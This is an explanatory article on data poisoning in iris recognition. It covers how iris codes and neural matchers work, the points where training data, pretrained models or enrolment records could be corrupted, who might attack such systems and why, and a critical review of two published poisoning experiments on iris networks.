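# Data poisoning in iris recognition systems

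## How does an iris recognition system work, and where can bad data enter it?

Iris recognition automatically identifies people by the texture of the iris, the coloured ring around the pupil. A camera photographs the eye, software turns the picture into a compact string of numbers, and the system compares that string with others on file. The texture is intricate, differs even between the two eyes of one person, and changes little over a lifetime, so the method suits large registers. Border agencies, prisons and aid programmes use iris recognition.

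Data poisoning is the deliberate corruption of data that an iris recognition system learns from or relies on. A poisoned system may mistake one person for another or fail to recognise someone enrolled in it, and these errors may continue long after the attack. How much of a system an attacker can poison depends on its design. Some systems use fixed formulas for every step, while others use neural networks trained on example images for some or all steps. Anyone who can alter the training examples may be able to alter the results.

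### From the eye to a stored template

During enrolment, an iris recognition system captures an image of a person's iris, processes it and stores the result under a name or number. To recognise someone later, it processes a new image in the same way and compares the result with the stored one. John Daugman, a computer scientist at Cambridge, wrote the first working algorithms in the 1990s. His paper *How Iris Recognition Works* (Daugman, 2004) explains them step by step, and later systems keep most of the sequence.

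Iris cameras normally use near-infrared light, at wavelengths of 700 to 900 nanometres. It does not bother the person being photographed, and it shows rich detail even in very dark irises. Daugman's software required an iris radius of at least 70 pixels and scored each video frame for focus. Other researchers have tried ordinary phone cameras and visible light, as in *Smartphone-based Iris Recognition through High-Quality Visible Spectrum Iris Capture* (2024), but dedicated infrared scanners remain the norm.

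Segmentation separates the iris from the rest of the image. Daugman's method tries circles of different centres and radii and keeps those across which brightness changes most sharply, one for the edge of the pupil and one for the outer edge of the iris. It then fits arcs to the eyelids and rejects the image if less than half of the iris is visible. This procedure isn't learned from training data. Many newer systems instead use a neural network that labels each pixel as iris or not iris.

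The next step unwraps the ring into a rectangle. Pupils widen and narrow, and people stand nearer or farther away, so raw pixel positions are useless for comparison. Daugman's "rubber sheet" model gives every point on the iris two coordinates: an angle θ around the pupil, and a depth r that runs from 0 at the pupil's edge to 1 at the outer edge, whatever the distance between them. The point at (r, θ) lies at

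(1 − r) × (pupil edge at θ) + r × (outer edge at θ)

so a dilated pupil compresses the texture in the photograph but hardly moves it in the rectangle.

Feature extraction turns the rectangle into bits. The software applies small wave-shaped filters, called Gabor wavelets, to many patches of the texture. Each filter returns a complex number, and the software keeps only the signs of its real and imaginary parts, which gives two bits per filter and 2,048 bits per eye. Daugman calls this string an iris code. Because the software discards the strength of each response, contrast and illumination have little effect on the code. A second string of 2,048 bits, the mask, marks the positions that an eyelid, eyelash or reflection has spoiled.

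The code and its mask together make up a template, the stored description of an iris. An enrolment record links one or more templates to an identity through an ordinary database entry. The template's bits contain nothing that ties them to a name, so a good template filed under the wrong person looks the same as one filed correctly.

### Comparing two iris codes

To compare two eyes, the system counts the positions at which their codes disagree, ignoring every position that either mask rules out, and divides by the number of positions left:

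HD = ‖(codeA ⊕ codeB) ∩ maskA ∩ maskB‖ / ‖maskA ∩ maskB‖

Here ⊕ is "exclusive or", which gives 1 where two bits differ and 0 where they agree. The symbol ∩ keeps a position only if both sides have a 1 there, and the double bars give the number of ones. The result is the masked, or fractional, Hamming distance. A distance of zero means the codes agree everywhere the masks allow a comparison.

The University of Cambridge's *Quick Primer* works through a comparison with eight bits. Code A is 11000100 and code B is 01101110. They differ at four of eight positions, a distance of 0.5, which is what chance would produce. But a person may have tilted their head between the two photographs, and a tilt shifts the whole code sideways. Moving code B one place to the left, with the first bit wrapping round to the end, gives 11011100, which differs from code A at only two positions, a distance of 0.25.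 Now add masks to that example, and suppose that an eyelash covered position 4 in the first image and a reflection covered position 8 in the second:

| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code A | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Code B, shifted | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Mask A | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Mask B | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
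| Counts as a difference | no | no | no | masked | yes | no | no | masked |

Six positions remain and one of them differs, so the distance falls to 1/6, or about 0.17. The system repeats this for a range of shifts, keeps the smallest distance, and declares a match if that distance is below a chosen threshold.

Real codes are much longer, and distances between images of the same eye are well separated from distances between images of different eyes. Karakosta, Alhedaithy and Knottenbelt (2026), in *Privacy-Preserving Iris Recognition*, ran a modern version of the pipeline with 16,384-bit codes and a threshold of 0.35. Two images of one eye differed at 1,914 of roughly 11,760 usable bits, a distance of 0.1627. Images of two different people differed at 4,736 of roughly 10,070, or 0.4703. Over 107 million comparisons among 1,000 people, the average distance was 0.239 for the same eye and 0.454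 for different eyes.

Daugman's argument for why this works is statistical. For two unrelated eyes, each compared bit is as likely to disagree as to agree, so the distance behaves like the share of heads in a long run of coin tosses. Because neighbouring bits are correlated, the 2,048 bits are equivalent to only about 249 independent tosses, but even 249 tosses very rarely come up less than a third heads. In 9.1 million comparisons of different eyes, taken at a single alignment, the smallest distance was 0.334. Lowering the threshold slightly makes a false match much less likely. The chance is about 1 in 26 million at a threshold of 0.32, according to *Alpha-wolves and Alpha-mammals* (2024), and about 1 in a billion at 0.30, according to the Cambridge primer.

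### Neural networks and embeddings

A neural network can replace the Gabor filters. It converts each image into an embedding, a list of numbers, so that embeddings of the same eye are close together and embeddings of different eyes are far apart. The network learns to compute these numbers from training photographs, and it learns which photographs show the same eye only from their labels.

Khan, Flynn and Czajka (2026), in *Lowering the Barrier to IREX Participation*, built one network of this kind in each of two common ways. Their TripletIris model learns from three images at a time: an anchor, a second image of the same eye, and an image of a different eye. The quantity that training tries to reduce is, in its usual form,

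max(0, distance(anchor, same eye) − distance(anchor, different eye) + margin)

which reaches zero only once the different eye is farther away than the same eye by at least the margin. Their ArcIris model instead gives every eye in the training set a central direction and penalises the angle between an image's embedding and the centre for its eye, with a fixed margin added to make the task harder. Either way, the system afterwards compares two embeddings by a simple distance or angle and applies a threshold, much as it would with iris codes. The difference lies in where the description came from. Engineers can predict the false-match rate of an iris code from coin-toss statistics. For an embedding they have to measure it.

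Systems also differ in whether they can recognise people who were not in their training data. *Iris Recognition from Websites and Social Media* (Donida Labati, Piuri and Scotti, 2026) describes networks that end in a classifier with one output per person. Such a system is closed-set, meaning that it chooses among the people in its training data, and adding someone new requires retraining at least part of it. An open-set system can compare people who were not in its training data. TripletIris and ArcIris work this way in use. ArcIris does not use the central directions it learned for its training eyes when matching, and a new person needs only an enrolment record. National registers and border systems need open-set operation because retraining a network for each new person would be impractical.

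Deployed systems use iris codes at scale today. World (formerly Worldcoin), which scans irises to check that each participant registers only once, says in *Iris Recognition Inference System* that it does this by encoding iris texture into an iris code. Khan and colleagues describe its open-source software as a close implementation of Daugman's approach, with Gabor wavelets and fractional Hamming distance, but with a neural network for segmentation. Donida Labati and colleagues still count the iris code among the most widely used techniques that do not rely on learning.

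It is much less clear how many commercial systems use learned features. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) runs a continuing test, IREX 10, on images that developers never see. As Khan and colleagues point out, most entries are closed-source, so we can't tell from the ranking how many of the leading matchers use learned features. The best public comparison is ArcIris, an embedding matcher trained on public data, which placed 27th of the 35 algorithms on the leaderboard in 2026. This shows that such a matcher can compete, but not that the 26 above it work the same way. Commercial systems probably include both learned and hand-designed matchers, in unknown proportions, and learned segmentation is probably common even where the iris code itself is not learned.

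### One-to-one, one-to-many, and the arithmetic of scale

In one-to-one comparison, or verification, a person claims an identity and the system compares the new image with the record for that identity. In one-to-many comparison, or identification, the system searches every record for a match, without a claimed identity. NIST notes that most flagship deployments of iris recognition use identification.

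A system can wrongly accept images of two different eyes as the same eye (a false match) or wrongly reject two images of the same eye (a false non-match). Moving the threshold makes one error rarer and the other more common. NIST's *IREX 10* page on performance metrics counts the corresponding errors per search. A false positive associates someone with an identity that is not theirs, and a false negative misses a person who is enrolled. The leaderboard ranks algorithms by their false negatives when false positives are fixed at 1% of searches. At that setting, ArcIris missed 4.8% of two-eye searches and TripletIris missed 32.6%. The test used field images, which suffer more from blur than laboratory images.

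The distinction between errors per comparison and errors per search matters because searches multiply chances. If P is the probability that one comparison produces a false match, then 1 − P is the probability that it does not, and a search of N unrelated records escapes without any false match with probability (1 − P)^N. Daugman's formula for at least one false match follows:

P(at least one) = 1 − (1 − P)^N

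If the false-match rate is one in a million, the chance that a search of a register of one million people returns no false matches is (1 − 0.000001)^1,000,000, or about 0.37. The search therefore returns at least one false match about 63% of the time, so a rate that seems excellent for unlocking a door is unusable for searching a register of that size.

| False-match rate per comparison | 1,000 records | 1 million records | 100 million records |
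|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 63% | almost certain | almost certain |
| 1 in 1 million | 0.1% | 63% | almost certain |
| 1 in 1 billion | 0.0001% | 0.1% | 9.5% |

The formula assumes that comparisons are independent, which is only approximately true of real eyes and cameras, but it gives the right order of magnitude. It also shows why laboratory accuracy can mislead. Karakosta and colleagues report an equal error rate (the point where both kinds of error are equally frequent) of 0.12%. At that setting, a search of just 1,000 records would return a false match about 70% of the time. NIST has dropped the equal error rate from IREX 10, saying that it describes thresholds far from those used in practice.

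Operators of large systems respond by tightening the threshold as the register grows. Daugman calculated that the threshold needs to drop only from 0.33 for a single comparison to 0.27 for a search of a million records to keep the overall risk of a false match steady. Deduplication is even more demanding. It checks each new enrolment against all existing records to see whether the person is already enrolled, so over time it compares everyone with everyone. A million people form about 500 billion pairs, which would produce about 500,000 false alarms at a false match rate of one in a million, or about 500 at one in a billion. Daugman later examined the 200 billion possible cross-comparisons among 632,500 iris images to set thresholds for national-scale searches.

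These figures describe accidental matches between uncorrupted records. They don't apply to a corrupted record, whose chance of matching the wrong person depends on what the attacker managed to do. In a one-to-one system, such a record does harm only when somebody claims that identity, whereas a one-to-many system compares against it in every search.

### Where bad data can enter

An attacker can introduce bad data in three places: the training images, a pretrained model that the developer gets from someone else, and the enrolment records.

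Training-set poisoning alters or adds training images or labels to change what a model learns. Iris networks need a lot of data, and developers seldom collect all of it themselves. Khan and colleagues trained their two matchers on 286,649 images of 2,759 eyes from about ten public collections. They trained their segmentation network on seven largely separate collections, with masks from several research groups marking the true iris region. Nobody has suggested that any of these collections is corrupt, but people handled each file and label and could have altered them. This includes the hand-drawn masks, which a segmentation network learns from as much as it does from the photographs.

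At its crudest, poisoning the training set makes a model perform worse. A more dangerous result is a backdoor, where the model learns to associate a chosen pattern, called the trigger, with an outcome the attacker wants, such as a particular identity. The trigger might be a small mark in the image or, in principle, something a person wears. The model behaves normally on images without the trigger, so it can pass ordinary accuracy tests, which use only such images.

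A pretrained model is a network that someone else has trained, which a developer then uses as is or trains further for a new task. The developer inherits whatever the network learned in its original training. An attacker with access to the model file can also change the network's numerical weights directly, without poisoning any images. Reusing models is normal in iris recognition. Karakosta and colleagues took their segmentation network from the Open Iris software instead of training one, and Khan and colleagues published their segmentation models so that others could build them into new matchers. Sharing models helps research and lets outsiders inspect them, but it also means that one bad component could reach many systems.

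Template poisoning corrupts an enrolment record without changing any model. It can happen at enrolment, when an operator links the wrong eye to a name or the camera captures something other than the applicant's own bare iris. It can also happen later, if someone edits the database or if the system accepts the wrong samples during template updates, which replace or extend a person's stored templates with newly accepted samples.

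How far each route is open depends on which parts of the system learned anything:

| Part of the system | Iris code, classical segmentation | Iris code, learned segmentation | Neural embeddings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Segmentation | fixed | trained, can be poisoned | usually trained, can be poisoned |
| Feature extraction | fixed | fixed | trained, can be poisoned |
| Liveness check | depends on design | depends on design | depends on design |
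| Enrolment records | exposed | exposed | exposed |

A Gabor filter is a formula with parameters that an engineer chose. It has no training set, so doctored eye images cannot plant a backdoor in it. This is an advantage of the older design, but a limited one, partly because not every system that produces binary codes uses fixed filters. HDBIF, another matcher that Khan and colleagues released, produces binary codes like Daugman's and uses Hamming distance, but its filters are learned from data on which parts of an iris people find salient.

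Bad data can also enter through learned segmentation. If a poisoned network misplaces the edge of the iris, it will distort the unwrapped rectangle, and the resulting code may no longer match the person's own template. Such a false non-match would hide that person from a watch-list. Impersonation looks harder, but a poisoned network could conceivably help by masking out too much of the iris. When fewer bits are left to compare, the distance between two unrelated eyes varies more. In Daugman's coin-toss model, with 249 effective tosses, the distance falls below 0.32 less than once in a hundred million single alignments. With a quarter as many tosses, it does so roughly once in 500. These figures are calculated from a simplified model, not measured in experiments, and the Cambridge primer notes that thresholds need adjusting for the number of bits available, which would reduce the effect. A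 system that applies one fixed threshold to the raw fraction of differing bits lacks that protection, unless it also rejects images that show too little iris.

The liveness check, or presentation attack detection, tests whether a live eye is in front of the sensor rather than a print, contact lens or screen. If a neural network performs this check, poisoned training data could teach it to accept a particular kind of fake while still rejecting others. The matcher would then process the fake as a real eye, even if the matcher itself had no learned components.

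Enrolment records remain vulnerable to bad data in every design. *Large-Scale MPC* (2024) describes World's uniqueness check, which computes the masked Hamming distance between a new code and each code in the database, then tests whether the number of differing bits is below a set fraction of the usable bits. The calculation assumes the stored codes are correct, so if one belongs to someone other than the person it is supposed to represent, the system will make a wrong identification even though it computes the distance correctly.

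### Neighbouring attacks, and a disputed word

Evasion alters the input at recognition time but doesn't change the system, so its effect ends when the altered image is no longer used. Typically the attacker computes a small change that makes a network trained on clean data give the wrong answer for an image. Poisoning changes something that persists, either a model's weights or a stored record.

A presentation attack puts an artefact, such as a printed iris or a patterned contact lens, in front of the sensor. It can work even when the matcher has no learned component. *Direct attacks using fake images in iris verification* (2008) examined this threat on a system that extracted features with fixed wavelets, which left nothing in the extractor to poison.

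Attacks can combine these methods. A backdoor needs poisoning beforehand and a trigger at recognition time, and if the trigger is a physical object, using it looks just like a presentation attack. Wearing a patterned lens during enrolment is a presentation attack that produces a poisoned template. An attack counts as poisoning only if it leaves the model or the stored records changed.

Authors disagree about how broadly to define poisoning. In the general study of attacks on machine learning, it means inserting samples into the training data so that the finished model errs. By that definition, a false entry in a database of iris codes is fraud or tampering, since no model trains on it. *Biometric Backdoors* (2019), a paper on face recognition by Lovisotto, Eberz and Martinovic, gives that general definition but widens it for biometrics to include poisoning a user's template as well as the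 neural network. It does so because developers increasingly use a finished network as a feature extractor without retraining it, while the collection of templates continues to receive new data. Some designs also fit a small classifier to each user's templates, which makes the templates training data in the strict sense.

The wider definition of data poisoning seems better suited to iris systems. If the matcher uses fixed filters, the narrow definition covers only segmentation and the liveness check, and leaves out the records used to establish a person's identity. The drawback of the wider definition is that it groups together attacks with very different requirements. Poisoning a training set requires access to a developer's data, perhaps years before deployment, while poisoning a template may take only a few minutes at an enrolment desk.

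## Why would an attacker poison an iris system?

An iris match can release a food ration or unlock a phone, and a failure to match can hide someone from a watch-list. Both give people a reason to corrupt an iris system. But an attacker can often get the same result more easily, for example by stealing a picture of somebody's eye. Poisoning makes sense only for someone who wants more than the easier attacks provide and has the access that poisoning requires.

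### What depends on an iris match today

Aadhaar, India's national identity scheme, is the largest register that holds iris data. The Unique Identification Authority of India (UIDAI) runs it, giving each resident a 12-digit number and collecting ten fingerprints, iris scans and a photograph at enrolment. UIDAI had issued 1.43 billion numbers by March 2026, according to its slides *Identity & Digital Frontiers*. The Ministry of Electronics & IT's *UIDAI enabling multi-modal authentication, facilitating periodic updation of details and strengthening infrastructure* (2026) reports about 1.34 billion live holders. Not all of them have iris scans on file, because the youngest children enrol without being scanned.

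Aadhaar uses biometrics to check for duplicates when someone enrols (deduplication) and later to confirm their identity (authentication). It handles about 90 million authentications a day, and 62% of all authentications to date have used biometrics. That share includes fingerprints and faces as well as irises, so the daily total greatly overstates how often access depends on an iris. The stakes can still be high, because food schemes that use Aadhaar authentication serve about 790 million people.

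The UN refugee agency, UNHCR, works with fewer people, but many of them have no other proof of identity. Its Biometric Identity Management System (BIMS) captures up to ten fingerprints, two irises and a face photograph at the first encounter, according to Ryo Inoue's article for the agency. By early 2024, BIMS held records of at least 13 million people, according to Biometric Update's *UNHCR biometric program facilitates cash aid delivery to 39k Afghan returnees*. UNHCR also uses a separate system from IrisGuard, first deployed in the Middle East. In 2026, UNHCR's head of biometrics said that one or both systems were operating in more than 95 countries, according to Biometric Update's *UNHCR looks to face biometrics as QR code standard advances*. In Iraq, refugees can withdraw cash with an iris scan, according to the Biometrics Institute's *20-year Anniversary Report*.

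World's iris check supports World ID, a proof-of-personhood scheme meant to show that a real person is behind an account. About 17.9 million people had signed up by April 2026, according to a company figure in Axios' *Sam Altman's "proof of human" company pushes into mainstream services* (2026). Some of them may not have had their eyes scanned, because the scheme also accepts a selfie or a government document as weaker verification. Zoom, DocuSign and Tinder are among the companies testing or adopting World ID, so a false registration could become useful on services that have no iris scanners.

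Some border agencies use iris matching to let registered travellers through automatic gates. The United Arab Emirates used it for the opposite purpose, building a register to recognise people it had expelled. The images in Daugman's national-scale comparison came from that programme. The smallest systems are in personal devices. Samsung's Galaxy S8 phone (2017) and Apple's Vision Pro headset (2024) can both unlock by comparing the user's iris with a record stored on the device.

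What an error does to someone depends on why the system is looking for a match:

| Use | False match | False non-match |
|---|---|---|
| Collecting food or cash | Someone else collects in the person's name, and the log shows that the person collected | The person leaves with nothing or has to prove their identity another way |
| Deduplication at enrolment | An honest newcomer looks like a cheat who has already enrolled | One person obtains two identities |
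| Border watch-list | Officers stop an innocent traveller | A listed person gets through |
| Gate for registered travellers | An impostor crosses under the traveller's name | The traveller has to see an officer |
| Unlocking a device | Someone else reads the owner's data | The owner types a passcode |

An impostor at a ration shop wants a false match, while someone seeking a second World ID or trying to get past a watch-list wants a false non-match. A false non-match is probably easier for a poisoner to cause.

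The harm from an error also depends on whether the person has another way to prove their identity. India's Aadhaar Act of 2016 bars denying benefits to eligible people because authentication failed, and requires that alternative means of identification be available. This protects people only if counter staff apply it. Refugees may have less to fall back on. In 2023 UNHCR told Rohingya refugees in two camps in Bangladesh to update their biometrics to keep receiving supplies, and the resulting dispute left some of them without food aid, according to Biometric Update's *UNHCR biometric verification standoff leaves 400 refugees off food aid list*. The dispute was about compliance and involved no matching error, but it shows how much can depend on having a valid record.

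### Why an irreplaceable iris matters less than it seems

The iris is useful for identification because it is stable, but this also makes a leak permanent, since people can't replace an iris the way they can a password. Karakosta and colleagues write that a thief might generate a fake iris image from a stolen code, search other databases for the same person, or combine the iris with false personal details to create a new identity.

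The same argument only partly applies to poisoning, because poisoning needn't reveal anything about the victim's eye. It corrupts a model or a record, and the operator can retrain the model or delete the false template and enroll the person again.

The victim can't repair the damage herself. If a backdoored network accepts impostors as a particular woman, she can't change her eye, and enrolling again may not help because the same network will process the new images. To correct a false record, the operator must first decide who the rightful person is, which the false record has put in doubt. The permanence of the iris also helps an attacker prepare, since a good picture of the target's eye taken years ago may still be usable.

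Karakosta and colleagues describe cancelable biometrics as a partial remedy for leaks. The system passes each template through a transformation that is hard to reverse and stores only the result. If the stored version leaks, the operator revokes it and issues a different one from the same eye. This does not prevent an impostor's iris from being stored under someone else's name, because the transformation works equally well on that iris.

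### Cheaper ways to pass as someone else

In May 2017 the Chaos Computer Club, a German hackers' association, unlocked a Galaxy S8 with a printed infrared photograph of the owner's eye and an ordinary contact lens placed on top to imitate the curve of a real eye. The attackers needed a usable photograph and a few minutes with the phone, but no access to Samsung's training data or the template stored on the device.

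A later attack does not even need a photograph. In *EMIRIS*, presented at the NDSS security symposium in 2025, Li, Wang and colleagues recovered iris images from the faint radio signals that a scanner emits while it works. A near-infrared sensor sends each picture to its processor one row of pixels at a time, and the wires between the two act as small antennas. The researchers found that the strength of the emission varies with the brightness of the pixels. Because the order of the pixels is fixed, they could turn the signal back into a picture.

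The recovered picture is noisy and lacks fine detail. To restore it, Li and colleagues used a diffusion model, a neural network that turns noise into a plausible image step by step. They trained it on 46,451 iris images from four existing collections. They assume the attacker can't touch the scanner, install anything in the room or photograph the victim, but must have an antenna nearby during the scan.

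The tests involved 50 volunteers and five neural networks for iris recognition from the research literature, with the volunteers' real irises already enrolled. Li and colleagues gave the reconstructed images to these networks and counted how often the networks accepted them:

| Source of the reconstructed images | Share accepted |
|---|---|
| Five sensors connected to small computers, average | 61.96% |
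| Three commercial iris scanners, average | 49.13% |
| All 3,324 samples | 53.47% |

Distance and walls made the attack less successful but did not stop it. Against the network that was easiest to fool, it succeeded 42.61% of the time from two metres away. In a separate test at one metre, the success rate fell from 63.64% with a clear line of sight to 29.75% through a brick wall.

These figures are less alarming than they look. The commercial scanners leaked the signals, but Li and colleagues did not show that the reconstructed images could fool those scanners. All five target systems were neural networks, so a matcher with fixed Gabor filters might respond differently. The network that was easiest to fool processes the whole eye region without first isolating the iris. Li and colleagues think it was vulnerable partly because their method reproduces the outline of the eye so well.

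Someone using this attack would still have to get the image into a working system. Li and colleagues say that liveness detection would stop a flat image. That seems too confident as a general claim, since a print and a contact lens fooled the Galaxy S8, and they also warn that artificial eyes and lenses can fool commercial systems. The attacker could instead insert the image digitally, behind the sensor. To prevent this, UIDAI has introduced scanners that sign and encrypt the biometric inside protected hardware, but the only certified models mentioned in its *Annual Report 2024-25* (2025) are five fingerprint devices.

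For a thief who wants to get into one phone once, either of these attacks looks far more practical than poisoning.

### What poisoning adds

An attacker with a stolen iris image can impersonate one person and must get a fake iris past the sensor every time. A better liveness check may stop this attack. A successful poisoning attack keeps working until someone finds and repairs the corrupted model or record.

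Several people can also benefit from the same attack. If a network has learned to associate a trigger with a particular identity, anyone who presents the trigger may, in principle, be matched to that identity, though a trigger worn on or near the eye might not survive image capture, segmentation and unwrapping. Similarly, where an enrolment record can hold more than one template, an attacker could add a second person's iris template to the rightful holder's record. Both people would then match, and the holder would notice nothing unusual at the scanner.

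An impostor whose own iris is in the record also has the advantage of presenting a real, living, uncovered eye. The liveness check is right to accept it, so improving that check won't stop them. An attacker whose backdoor needs a patterned lens or some other visible object lacks this advantage, unless they have poisoned the liveness check too.

A backdoor in a shared model could also spread to the products built on it, but the attacker may not know which products use the model, what their developers changed, or whether later training weakened the backdoor.

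Uncertainty is a major drawback of poisoning training data. An attacker can test a printed photograph, adjust it and try again, but one who plants bad images in a dataset may wait years to learn whether anybody trained a model on them. A national register will also mostly contain people whose eyes were never in that dataset. Poisoning enrolment records is faster and more predictable, but it usually requires a dishonest official or a way past the enrolment checks.

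### Who could do it

The people in a position to poison an iris system have very different kinds of access:

| Attacker | Access | Entry point within reach | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data supplier | Images, identity labels or iris masks that others train on | Training data for segmentation, a learned matcher or the liveness check | Does not control how the developer trains the model |
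| Model provider | The complete network, including its weights | Pretrained model | May not know how customers adapt or use it |
| Training insider | The developer's data, code and weights, perhaps also its tests | Training data and the finished model | Colleagues and internal records may expose the change |
| Enrolment operator | The camera, the applicant and the form that links an eye to a name | Enrolment records, both new and updated | Normally cannot change the model |
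| Person at the sensor | Their own eye and anything they wear or hold | Their own record at enrolment, and later updates if the system accepts them | Cannot choose the name on the record without false documents or help |

An insider involved in training has the most power, because they may be able to both plant a backdoor and influence the tests meant to catch it. Data suppliers have the least control but are probably the hardest to screen, since many people handle public data collections.

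Enrolment operators deserve more attention than their technical access might suggest because there are so many of them. In March 2025 Aadhaar had 64,253 enrolment and update centres. Over the preceding year UIDAI issued about 22 million new numbers and processed about 283 million updates to existing records. Many of those updates changed an address or phone number but not the biometrics. In the annual report, UIDAI's chairperson writes of being troubled by overcharging by enrolment agents and "the instances of fraud", but doesn't say whether any involved false biometrics. UIDAI also refers to the national security risks of fraudulent enrolment, and now sends applications from new adult enrollees to state governments, which verify their personal details and documents.

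A shortage of staff could make refugee registration easier to attack. UNHCR supported the registration of 1.9 million people in 2025, down from 2.7 million the year before. UNHCR's *Access to territory, registration and documentation* (2026) attributes the loss of almost half the agency's registration capacity to funding shortfalls, and adds that its capacity to verify existing data also fell substantially. A false record would therefore be more likely to go unnoticed, although there is no sign in the report that anyone has corrupted the records. Inoue writes that UNHCR also plans unattended kiosks where refugees can verify their own biometrics, and it has tested how well scanners for these kiosks detect fake fingers. A fake or a visible trigger would be easier to use with no staff member watching.

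These types of attacker can overlap. UIDAI says it aims to improve its liveness models "through continuous training". If such a system learned from images captured in ordinary use, people at the sensor would also supply training data, although each would contribute very little. Attackers can also cooperate. A training insider might plant a trigger for others to use, or an applicant might bribe an enrolment operator.

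### Would anyone notice a real attack?

Enrolment fraud leaves people, documents and devices to investigate, and it has become public more than once. In 2018, for example, journalists reported on a doctored version of the Aadhaar enrolment software. Poisoned training data is much harder to detect, so the public might well not know if someone has already used it against a biometric model in real use.

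A backdoor that gets past a customer's accuracy tests may stay hidden even in use, because the log records only a successful match. A false rejection caused by poisoning would also look like any other mismatch unless someone investigated the model. The Indian ministry lists biometric mismatches among the reasons Aadhaar authentication fails, along with poor connections, faulty devices and invalid one-time passwords.

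Even an investigator who suspected that the model had been poisoned would need evidence that may no longer exist, such as the original training images, their labels and a record of who changed them. Outside researchers can't inspect a closed-source matcher. A company that found a backdoor would have commercial reasons to fix it quietly.

A lack of public reports would be weak evidence that poisoning attacks on iris systems don't happen, and no evidence that they do. Attacks may go unreported, or few people may have tried them, since easier attacks exist and most criminals have no access to training data. Public reports would be scarce in either case, so they are a poor guide to the risk. Controlled experiments can at least establish what an attacker could achieve with a given kind of access.

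## What have poisoning experiments on iris images shown?

Researchers appear to have tampered with the training of iris recognition networks in only two published experiments. In 2019, researchers hid a backdoor in a face recognition model, and the backdoor still worked after they adapted the model to irises as a customer might. In 2023, another group altered training images while networks were learning from them. Those networks became less confident but still named the right person almost as often as before. The two attacks require very different kinds of access, and neither experiment used a complete iris recognition system.

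### Altering images while a network trains

A network goes through its training images many times, and each full pass is an epoch. In *An Incremental Gray-box Physical Adversarial Attack on Neural Network Training*, Al-qudah, Aloqaily and colleagues (2023) attacked the copy of the images that a training program holds in memory between epochs. They argue that developers check a dataset before training and pay little attention to it afterwards. All their changes were digital, but they call the attack "physical" because it pastes patches onto images, an idea borrowed from attacks that imitate real objects.

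Al-qudah and colleagues used the 37,912 images that one sensor captured in 2009 for CASIA Iris Subject Ageing, a Chinese collection. The images show the left and right eyes of 48 people. Some people wear glasses or have their eyes partly closed, and some images are very dark. The researchers trained three standard image classifiers (DenseNet, VGG and Xception) for ten epochs each to identify which of the 48 people an image showed. They kept back 100 images of each person for testing.

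The attacker picks a share of the training images at random and changes them in one of two ways. The local strategy covers a patch of random size and position in each image with pixels from a picture of a human eye. The global strategy replaces the whole image with another from the training set. Neither strategy changes the labels. With 48 people in the set, a substitute image usually shows someone other than the person on the label, so global replacement in effect mislabels most of the images it changes.

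Besides the strategy, the attacker chooses a fraction and a frequency. The fraction is the share of images altered in one round, and Al-qudah and colleagues tried 5%, 10%, 15% and 20%. The frequency is how often a round takes place. At one extreme the attack ran after every epoch, and at the other it ran only once, after the first. Each round draws from the whole training set again and earlier changes stay in place, so the damage accumulates. If each round alters a fraction α, the expected share of images altered at least once after n rounds is

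1 − (1 − α)^n

Only nine rounds matter in a ten-epoch run, because a change made after the tenth epoch comes too late to affect training. The formula then gives these shares for an attack after every epoch:

| Altered in each round | Altered by the start of the last epoch |
|---|---|
| 5% | 37% |
| 10% | 61% |
| 15% | 77% |
| 20% | 87% |

The description "5 to 20% of training images" fits only the version of the attack that alters images once. Al-qudah and colleagues stopped at 20% because other poisoning research rarely goes higher, but altering 20% of the images after every epoch is a much heavier attack than altering 20% once.

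### Did that attack work?

Al-qudah and colleagues judged the attack by two measures of effectiveness and two of stealth. The first measure of effectiveness uses the loss, the error score that training tries to reduce. They averaged its change from one epoch to the next:

average loss change = sum of (loss in this epoch − loss in the epoch before) / (number of epochs − 1)

The loss rose for all three networks when the attack ran after every epoch and altered at least 10% of the images each time. When the attack ran only once, the loss still fell, but more slowly than in clean training.

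This average change in loss depends only on the first and last losses, because the intermediate losses cancel when the changes are added up. It therefore can't show whether training was unstable along the way. The loss also seems to be calculated on the training images, which became more corrupt with each round. Even a network that had learned all 48 people perfectly would have a high loss when measured against wrong labels, so a rising loss is poor evidence that a network has become worse at recognising real eyes.

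The second measure of effectiveness is confidence, which is the probability a classifier gives to the person it picks, averaged over the test images. Under the most damaging settings, confidence fell by 15.37% for DenseNet, 14.68% for VGG and 24.88% for Xception. The Xception figure comes from global replacement of 20% of the images after every epoch. Doing the same replacement only once lowered Xception's confidence by 5%.

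For stealth, they checked training time and accuracy. The attack never added more than 63 seconds to training. For accuracy they used the F-score, which combines two questions about each person: how many of the images assigned to them are really theirs, and how many of their images the network finds. It fell by an average of 1.2% for DenseNet, 1.9% for VGG and 1.5% for Xception. These are averages over mild and harsh settings, whereas the confidence figures are the worst cases, so setting the two side by side exaggerates the contrast. The contrast is still real, and it has a simple explanation. Suppose a clean network gives these probabilities for a picture of Anna, and a poisoned one spreads them more widely:

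| | Anna | Ben | Carl |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean network | 0.90 | 0.06 | 0.04 |
| Poisoned network | 0.68 | 0.20 | 0.12 |

Confidence has dropped by about a quarter, but the top answer is still Anna, so the F-score does not change.

In a real system, lower confidence could cause a false non-match. If the operator rejected every answer with confidence below 0.8, the system would reject Anna when using the poisoned network. Al-qudah and colleagues set no such threshold, so their results don't show how often this would happen.

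They conclude that the attack was effective in all their experiments, which is fair given that they define its goal as disturbing training and blurring the probabilities. But the attack was untargeted, and they did not show the system identifying one person's eye as that of another person chosen by the attacker. If the F-score moved in step with accuracy, the average drop amounts to roughly 60 to 90 extra mistakes among 4,800 test images, and the attacker cannot choose whose images are affected. This would be of little use to an impostor. It might suit someone trying to disrupt the system, though they would presumably want a bigger effect.

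The experiment also didn't test the claim that the attack is stealthy, since nobody tried to detect it, either by eye or with software. Developers normally watch the loss during training, and a loss that ends higher than it started is an obvious sign of a problem. The settings that raised the loss most would therefore be the easiest to notice.

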